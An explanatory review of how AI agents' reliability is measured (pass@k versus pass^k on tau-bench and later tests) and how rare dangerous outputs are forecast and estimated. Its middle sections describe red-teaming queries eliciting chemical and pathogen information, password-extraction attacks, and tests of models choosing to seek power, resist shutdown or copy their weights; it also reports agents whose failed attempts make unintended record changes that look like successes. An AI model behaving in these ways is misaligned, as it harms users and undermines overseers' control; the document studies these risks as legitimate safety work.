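An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, such as an airline's booking system. When a customer asks an agent to change a booking, it has to succeed on its only attempt, whereas someone trying to misuse a language model can try many times and needs only one harmful answer. Testers who run an agent several times on one task can count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, or only if every attempt does. The same agent can look excellent by the first measure and poor by the second.

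### A simulated service desk

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks at a shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, the agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model, uses software tools to read and change the company's records, and has to follow a written policy.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change and tells the customer how much each option would save. A program checks this by comparing the final database with the only correct result and searching the agent's messages for the two amounts. This check misses some mistakes, such as returning the bottle before the customer confirms, which breaks the policy.

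Every attempt at a task starts from the same database and the same instructions to the simulated customer. The conversations still differ because the software samples the customer's words at temperature 1.0. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero.

### At least once or every time

For a single task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

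pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k).

One of these formulas gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain at least one success. The other gives the share in which every attempt succeeds.

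Suppose an agent succeeds on 9 of 10 attempts and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 attempts. Only one attempt failed, so every group of five contains a success and pass@5 is 1. In 126 of the groups, all five attempts succeeded, so pass^5 is 0.5.

A simpler method is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.9^5, or 0.59. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* why this shortcut is too high on average. If the true success rate is 0.9, the true pass^5 is 0.59, but the shortcut averages 0.65 over many sets of ten attempts because lucky sets raise the average more than unlucky ones lower it. The estimate from groups averages exactly the true value.

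As k grows, pass@k tends to 1 for any task with some chance of success, and pass^k tends to 0 for any task with some chance of failure. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent may pass, and pass^k approaches the share that it must pass, in De Nicola and Hennessy's sense of "may" and "must". At finite k, both metrics can be far from these limits. A task with a 99% success rate still has a pass^8 of 92%, and one with a 1% success rate has a pass@8 of only 8%. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

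An agent that samples from the full softmax distribution can produce almost any output, so as k grows, pass@k approaches 1 and pass^k approaches 0 whether the agent is good or bad. The differences between agents show up at moderate values of k.

### What an average leaves out

An agent's average success rate does not determine its pass^k. With an average of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90, depending on how the agent's success rate varies across tasks. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, pass^8 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^8, or 0.58. If it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest, pass^8 is 0.90.

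However, pass^8 describes eight attempts at the same task. If eight customers bring eight tasks drawn independently at random, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.43 for each of these agents. A company therefore needs the average success rate to know how often it will get through a day without a failure, and pass^k to find out whether the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to debug and to deploy safely than one that fails unpredictably. The company could, for example, send those tasks to human staff.

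### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The best agent in the original τ-bench experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It succeeded on 61% of single attempts at shop tasks and 35% at airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%, but it would have been only 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it.

Errors in the benchmark caused some of the failures. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, the revised τ-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or whose correct result can vary. An unsolvable task lowers every score, and one whose correct result varies can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. The test's customers are also simulated, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes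 for human ones.

The successor *τ²-Bench* (2025) added telecom support tasks, in which the agent must guide customers who have their own tools. With one attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on these as on the airline tasks, but its pass^k fell faster on telecom as k increased. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind these tests, released τ³-bench, which adds voice calls and searches through company documents. Sierra found that some lower-scoring models were much more consistent across repeated attempts.

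Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models are more reliable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on 165 research tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed, so the score measures repeatability rather than skill.

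Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. A broader reliability score, which also covers reworded instructions, software faults and how well the agent judges its own success, improved only slightly in two years. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in use. They left safety violations out of the overall score because an average can hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

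Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used far more attempts. They gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
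| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra passed more than three times as many tasks on every attempt as Kimi-K3 did. Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for Astra.

With 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks passed every time, which is 13.4% for Kimi-K3. Li and colleagues report 17.6% because they use the shortcut of raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.36 instead of zero. They chose the shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely separates models on difficult tasks. They also count system errors as failures, so an agent can lose a perfect record because of an error it didn't cause.

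Their results show a problem with relying on retries. A programmer can often use automatic tests to pick the one working program out of ten attempts. But in an analysis of 12 models on the business tasks, 81% of failed attempts ended normally after changing at least one record, so they could easily pass for successes. In 43% of failures, the agent had made an extra, unintended change. The researchers reset the database before every attempt, but a company that retries a failed refund may already have sent money to the wrong person.

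### Consistency depends on the task

The gap between pass@k and pass^k varies widely in other recent tests. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on each of 50 desktop computer tasks. The agent passed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. Its average was 87.2%, its pass@5 was 88% and its pass^5 was 84%, so a single run of the benchmark would have given a score close to all three. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model passed 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts but passed none of them all eight times, a gap of 76 percentage points.

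The same model can be consistent in one kind of work and erratic in another. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 82 every time. On the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Sol was the more consistent of the two. Both models averaged 44%, but Sol's pass^8 was 18% and Astra's was 13%. Astra had the higher pass@8, at 76% compared with Sol's 64%. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 69% on one attempt but had a pass^8 of 44%.

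Astra was again more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 on the 250 tasks in *CWE-bench* (2026), which involve repairing security weaknesses in software. Astra passed 138 tasks on all four attempts and Opus passed 132, but Opus passed 198 at least once, compared with 182 for Astra.

Small benchmarks leave a lot of uncertainty about tasks outside them, and extra attempts remove only part of it. Milletarì and Kundu show that if a tester draws M tasks at random and runs each n times, the variance of the average success rate is

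(τ² + q/n) / M,

where τ² is the variance of p between tasks and q is the average of p(1 − p). More attempts shrink only q/n. In their simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points. A tester who treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would get 2.5.

They also studied how training changed Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Li and colleagues had trained further on business tasks. The training raised its average success rate from 52% to 61% but hardly changed its pass@5 and pass@20. This suggests the model mainly became more dependable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

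### What repeated failure shows about capability

One success shows that a model can do a task, if the judge scored it correctly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can therefore establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities, but not upper bounds.

Part of the difficulty is that an attacker may try thousands of times. If a model fails all 100 attempts to break into a test network, its success rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

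A longer test would tighten this bound, but the bound would still apply only to the prompts and tools tested. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw) in a security benchmark. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The first result was accurate for the original setup, but a larger sample from that setup would not have predicted the improvement.

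Developers still need something like an upper bound to argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an inability argument and notes that developers were relying mainly on such arguments at the time. They try to approach that bound through stronger elicitation, which means working harder to draw out what the model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends using about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing as a motivated attacker would. Evaluators should also test a version of the model without safeguards that suppress its abilities.

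Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to find everything that attackers could get a model to do, not everything it can do. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model have an advantage over attackers who can't, but they lose it if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Even with this advantage, they might not match a hostile state.

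Barnett and Thiergart reject the reply for a model that acts on its own, because such a model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out. Fine-tuning may not reveal these abilities either, because it works when people can supply examples of the behaviour, and nobody has examples of an attack that humans have not yet discovered.

So even for misuse, the upper bound depends on an assumption about how much effort and skill attackers will bring, and evaluators' failed attempts cannot confirm that assumption. The Google DeepMind paper does not settle how much elicitation is enough, since there is always another way to improve a model's performance.

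*Safety Cases* (2024) deals with this uncertainty by requiring a large margin of safety. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had such a margin because it was so weak that better tools are unlikely to make it dangerous. A model that narrowly fails a test of dangerous capabilities has no such margin. The margin also shrinks as models improve, and a model that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities already.

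## Forecasting the worst query from a small evaluation set

A developer whose model lacks a large margin of safety needs to estimate how it will behave on untested queries. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed extrapolating from the tested queries that come closest to failing. This method can estimate the risk of much rarer failures than the rule of three can, but it assumes that the riskiest untested queries continue a pattern found in the tested ones.

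### Near misses

If a developer runs 1,000 queries once each and sees no failures, the record would almost certainly have looked the same whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion. Measuring every query's elicitation probability distinguishes these cases and also shows how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the set of queries grows. If the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of about 10^−5 and the riskiest in 1,000 has about 10^−3, a set of 100,000 probably contains a query with an even higher probability.

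Jones and colleagues define Q(n) so that one query in n has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or higher. In this example, the top 1% of queries start at Q(100) = 10^−5, and the top 0.1% start at Q(1,000) = 10^−3. They forecast the worst-query risk in a deployment of n queries as Q(n). An evaluation of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of Q(n) up to about n = 1,000, and estimating Q(n) for larger n requires extrapolation.

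### A straight line through ten scores

Extrapolating the probabilities directly can give impossible values. In the example, multiplying the number of queries by 10 multiplies the highest probability by 100. At that rate, Q(10,000) would be 0.1 and Q(100,000) would be 10, but a probability can't exceed 1.

Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

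ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as p rises from 0 to 1, so any extrapolated score converts back into a valid probability. A probability of 10^−5 has a score of −2.44, 10^−3 has a score of −1.93, and 50% has a score of 0.37.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

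ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Write ψₙ for the score that corresponds to Q(n). By definition, a share of 1/n of the queries lies above it, so −ln n = aψₙ + b. Solving for the score gives

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this formula with ln n − b, which does not follow from the previous step of their derivation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with ln n + b. The example confirms the plus sign, since the line through its two points has a = −4.51 and b = −15.62. With these values and n = 1,000, the formula gives the 10^−3 used in the fit if the sign is plus, but more than 99% if it is minus. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because forecasts made with the wrong sign could not have been as accurate as the published ones.

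Jones and colleagues fit a and b by ordinary least squares to only the ten highest scores in the evaluation. With 1,000 queries, those scores run from about the 1-in-100 level to the 1-in-1,000 level. A forecast for 100,000 queries therefore extends the line across another factor of 100 in rarity, from data that span only a factor of 10.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. By its central theorem, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws can settle into only three stable shapes after suitable rescaling. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which each fixed increase in a high score divides the share of cases above it by the same factor. This relationship is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

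The theorem doesn't establish which of the three shapes applies to a language model, or how large a sample must be before the line is straight enough to use. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape by analogy with training, where a model's performance improves predictably with more computing. They suggest that taking the worst of more queries is also a kind of optimisation. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

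### A worked forecast

Converting the scores back into probabilities gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. The factor doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, so it is easiest to work in powers of ten. In the example, the exponent shrinks from 5 to 3, which is a factor of 0.6:

| Queries (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Forecast for the worst query |
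|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 22% |

The same line reaches 50% at about 32 million queries, so roughly one query in 32 million would fail at least half the time. Jones and colleagues call this share the behaviour frequency. To forecast the aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, from the measured values for ordinary queries and from the line for queries beyond the evaluation's range.

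If the line in the example describes the whole tail, 1,000 queries run once each have about a 1% chance of producing at least one failure. With 100,000 queries, that chance rises to about 58%, even though the worst query's forecast failure probability is only 8.3%. The rest of the risk comes from the many queries ranked just below the worst one. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk can be high when no single query has a high elicitation probability.

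Small errors in the evaluation can change the forecast a lot. If Q(1,000) in the example were about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 8.3% to 1.9%. If it were three times as large, the forecast would rise to 24%. The highest probability in a set of 1,000 queries can easily vary that much by chance. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this variation somewhat, but Jones and colleagues still list sensitivity to the particular evaluation set as a weakness.

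### Why Q(n) is not an upper bound

On average, a deployment of n queries contains one query with an elicitation probability above Q(n). The chance that it contains at least one is about 63%, just as it is for failures that average one per deployment. So even if a developer knew Q(n) exactly, the worst query would exceed it in about 63% of deployments.

In the example, the worst of 100,000 queries exceeds 8.3% in 63% of deployments, 10% in half, and 28% in one out of 20. For a limit that holds in 95% of deployments, a developer would have to read the line at about 20 times the planned number of queries, which gives 28%. That would allow for chance in which queries arrive, but not for error in the line.

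### Tests on dangerous chemicals and pathogens

To test the forecasts' accuracy, Jones and colleagues needed deployments whose true worst case they could measure. They chose questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers measured the elicitation probability of these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They then split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

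They compared the Gumbel-tail method with the simpler log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and calculates the expected maximum. The log-normal method relies mostly on ordinary queries, so the comparison shows whether looking only at the riskiest ones helps. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. Its last two rows come from the experiments on misaligned choices described below.

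| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better, but its average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude is still a factor of nearly 50. Its error fell from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improved.

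The forecasts varied widely in accuracy, which the average error does not show. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. Anthropic's summary of the work highlights a better result, that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

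Underestimates matter most for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A perfect forecast of Q(n) would underestimate that risk 63% of the time, although Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would do so half the time. The 34% rate therefore means that the Gumbel-tail method usually overestimates Q(n). A developer who treated its forecast as a ceiling would still have been wrong about one time in three.

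The forecasts can help with decisions that don't require an upper bound. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who can generate many attack queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The tester uses small samples from both models to forecast which option will find the more dangerous query. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

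### One fixed text as a stand-in

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed text, such as a particular sentence about how to make chlorine gas, or of one key word within it. They did not measure how often a model gives a harmful answer. Measuring a fixed text takes little compute, because the model's token probabilities give its exact probability, even when that is far too small to estimate by sampling. But this method leaves out every other way of giving the same information, including equally harmful ones such as the same sentence with its two halves swapped.

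Using a fixed text is a reasonable way to test whether the highest values in a large set of queries follow a line. It gives weaker evidence that the line for real harm has the same slope, because a query could make a harmful answer much more likely without making that exact text more likely.

Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 answers to each of up to 10,000 queries, or 500 where too few queries produced any useful answers. An answer counted as useful if it contained a keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. This criterion covers many more answers than one fixed sentence, but it would also count a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners.

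The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 powers of ten when assuming that the deployment would contain nothing worse than the evaluation. Jones and colleagues also looked at cases where no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did. The method correctly forecast a probability above 50% in 75% of these cases. This figure doesn't measure how often the method predicts such a rise when none occurs.

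These errors are much smaller than in the fixed-text tests partly because the task was easier. The deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities had to be high enough to measure with a few hundred answers. At 500 answers per query, a query with a probability of 10^−5 has a 99.5% chance of showing no hits. Its estimated probability is then zero and its score is minus infinity, which cannot be plotted. Direct sampling could not have supplied the numbers in the worked example.

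Sampling noise can also create a slope where none exists. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and a tester draws 100 answers to each. By chance, about three of the queries will elicit the behaviour five or more times. The ten highest estimates will then rise towards 5% or 6%, and the line through them will predict even riskier queries in a larger deployment, although every query is equally risky.

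Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for 7,725 reworded queries. From 30% of these queries, they predicted the chance that at least one of n unseen queries would exceed a given risk, and the predictions agreed well with the other 70%. But the researchers did not extend the tail beyond the highest probability in the evaluation set, and rewordings of the same request could appear on both sides of the split, so the test was much easier than forecasting the risk of new requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use a few attempts to predict an attacker's success after many repeated attempts.

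### Misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the method works when nobody is trying to cause harm. Companies usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "you are a legal assistant", and some system prompts might make misaligned behaviour more likely. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones, and combined them with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. In one question, the model had to choose between accepting a temporary shutdown for updates and resisting it. The elicitation probability was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned option.

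On average, the forecast for the worst system prompt was within 5 percentage points of the true probability, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases the errors were 14 and 18 percentage points, respectively. The two methods had similar errors when the researchers averaged the model's answers over sets of ten questions.

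Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were synthetic and that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

### How far the line goes

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, because measuring the ground truth for a billion queries would be too expensive. They expect the method to extend to deployments of that size and describe this as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and the tests give no direct evidence beyond a factor of about 1,000. A slight bend in the line would cause a larger error over that longer range.

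The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by evaluating on past usage or running a small public trial, but attackers who adapt to the model's replies can still change the distribution afterwards.

### Why forecasts usually come out too high

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where the forecast's errors come from. One source is present even when the tail is perfectly straight and the evaluation set is representative.

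Fitting the line requires an estimate of how rare each of the ten highest scores is. The method places the highest of 1,000 scores at 1 in 1,001, which is correct on average for the share of queries above it. But the line uses the logarithm of that share, and averaging the logarithms gives a typical rarity of about 1 in 1,780 for the highest score and 1 in 105 for the tenth-highest. The method therefore treats the scores as covering a tenfold range of rarity, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,001, when they typically cover a 17-fold range. As a result, the risk appears to climb faster than it does, and the forecast tends to be too high.

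With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation, the forecast is substantially too high on average. In the worked example, Schwarzer and Niekum's results give an average forecast of about 21% for the worst of 100,000 queries, compared with about 11% for the actual worst query (averaging the scores and then converting back). This fits the tests by Jones and colleagues, who underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. In their red-teaming experiment, the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

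Placing the scores differently could remove the average bias, but not the random variation around it. An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* described overprediction as erring on the side of safety. In the later version, Schwarzer and Niekum warn that overprediction is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail.

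A straight-line forecast can be too high or too low because real tails may curve. If scores followed a normal distribution, a line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels would put the 1-in-100,000 level at 4.62 standard deviations above the mean, higher than its true value of 4.26. If the tail curves the other way, so that high scores are more common than the line implies, the forecast is too low.

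### A rare group that the evaluation misses

A rare kind of dangerous query can cause a much larger underestimate. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual phrasing that makes the model comply half the time, while all other queries follow the line in the worked example. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none with the unusual phrasing. The forecast for 100,000 queries would then be about 8%, but the deployment would contain around ten queries that each make the model comply half the time.

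In general, if the rare group makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that it is absent from an evaluation of m queries but present in a deployment of n is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

This is close to 1 whenever the group is much rarer than one in m but much more common than one in n. Schwarzer and Niekum subtract an "occupancy term" from the forecast error to account for such a group, and this term can outweigh the usual bias towards overprediction. A better curve would not solve the problem, because no method can predict rare queries from common ones that carry no information about them.

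Real conversations can also produce large underestimates, though a missing group is not the only possible cause. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used an evaluation of 250 prompts to forecast a deployment of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

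An offensive first word is a minor harm, and these models were much smaller than the leading ones. But the error was in the opposite direction from what Jones and colleagues usually found, so a developer cannot assume that a forecast for a new model or a new kind of query will overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum responded by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They used the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

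A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses an input's score in training only when the resulting adjustment would lower that score.

They tested it on a password game, in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, is told never to reveal a password. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to get the password. About one in 300 came from an automated search for text that would make the model reveal it. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these stronger attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

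Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly 8. Training the model just not to leak the password and correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the improvement was a factor of 14. Ordinary training to perform that task better did about as well, with a factor of 15.

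The password result is of limited use because training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which leaves a developer little need to forecast this attack. A gentler version of the method is more informative because it aims to make the risk predictable while changing the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of the 40 test sets.

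The risk score covers only the first word or part of a word in each reply, so a model might learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model with 4 billion parameters. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version leaked it in none.

The training requires large sets of inputs that include rare, dangerous ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models on new passwords, grids and prompts, but only of the kinds they had used in training. Their results therefore don't show that the forecast would remain accurate for an attack missing from both the training and the evaluation, such as a hidden trigger.

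## Estimating events too rare to sample directly

Forecasts like these start from measured elicitation probabilities, many of which are too small to estimate by direct sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up a small test problem for comparing other ways to estimate such small probabilities. The work was done at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that hopes these estimates could help limit the worst behaviour of AI systems.

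The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a random input of 21 to 34 tokens and always outputs its most probable next token, so all the randomness is in the input. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes the model output a particular target token. There are eight kinds of input, including random hexadecimal strings, random English words, and the words "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters.

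Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per model and kind of input, with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs. If a target token has a probability of one in ten million, direct sampling with that many runs has a 0.65% chance of producing the token even once, so it would almost always give an estimate of zero.

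### Two ways to search

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to the model's inputs instead of its answers. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target output more likely, then reweight the inputs that produce it.

The simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), begins with a batch of 256 ordinary random inputs. For each position, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each token would raise or lower the target's score. It then makes the tokens that raise the score more likely at that position, draws a new batch, and updates its estimates. After 256 batches, its final estimate is the average of the reweighted results.

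This method chooses the token at each position independently, so it can miss combinations of tokens. If the model outputs the target only when the last two input tokens are identical, no token looks helpful on its own.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it scores the whole input. It takes a random walk, changing one token at a time. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a replacement, and accepts or rejects the change according to a standard rule. In the long run, the walk visits each input x in proportion to

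p(x) · exp(z(x)/T),

where p(x) is the input's original probability, z(x) is the target's score, and T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. The method discards the early steps, which still depend on the starting point, and reweights the rest.

### Two ways to extrapolate

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, record what happens inside it, and extrapolate, without looking for an input that produces the target.

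Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score on each input. The model outputs the target when this gap is zero. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a gap of zero is five standard deviations below the average. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a gap that low is about 3 in 10 million. Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted formula and intended the method only as a simple baseline.

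Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which the model calculates its token scores. It finds the direction in which the smallest change to these activations would produce the target token. It then splits the activations from each input into a part along that direction and a remainder, and combines the part from one input with the remainder from another. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the number of inputs used to calculate the true probabilities. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the target token has the highest score, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

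If both parts contribute equally to the target's score, estimating an event with probability p takes roughly 1/√p inputs instead of 1/p. For a one-in-100-million event, that is 10,000 inputs instead of 100 million. But the method assumes the two parts are independent, while Wu and Hilton choose them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Some combinations may therefore be far more or less common than the method assumes.

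### Which methods came closest

The table shows the factor by which each method's estimates are typically off, calculated from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The last row shows the error from giving the same estimate for every target, which is effectively all that direct sampling could do on this budget.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
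| MHIS (search) | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| ITGIS (search) | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| QLD (extrapolation) | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| GLD (extrapolation) | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Same answer every time | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods on average, though the ranking varied between kinds of input. MHIS did best on the largest model, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. QLD improved with a much larger budget but levelled off at a worse result than the search methods, so its error came mainly from the independence assumption rather than from too few samples.

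The improvement over a constant answer is useful but modest. These figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

### A probability without an example

A search method has to find at least one input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen string, so a search for one will find nothing and estimate a probability of zero. But anyone who treats the hash as random can immediately estimate that each of the 2^256 possible outputs has a probability of about 10^−77.

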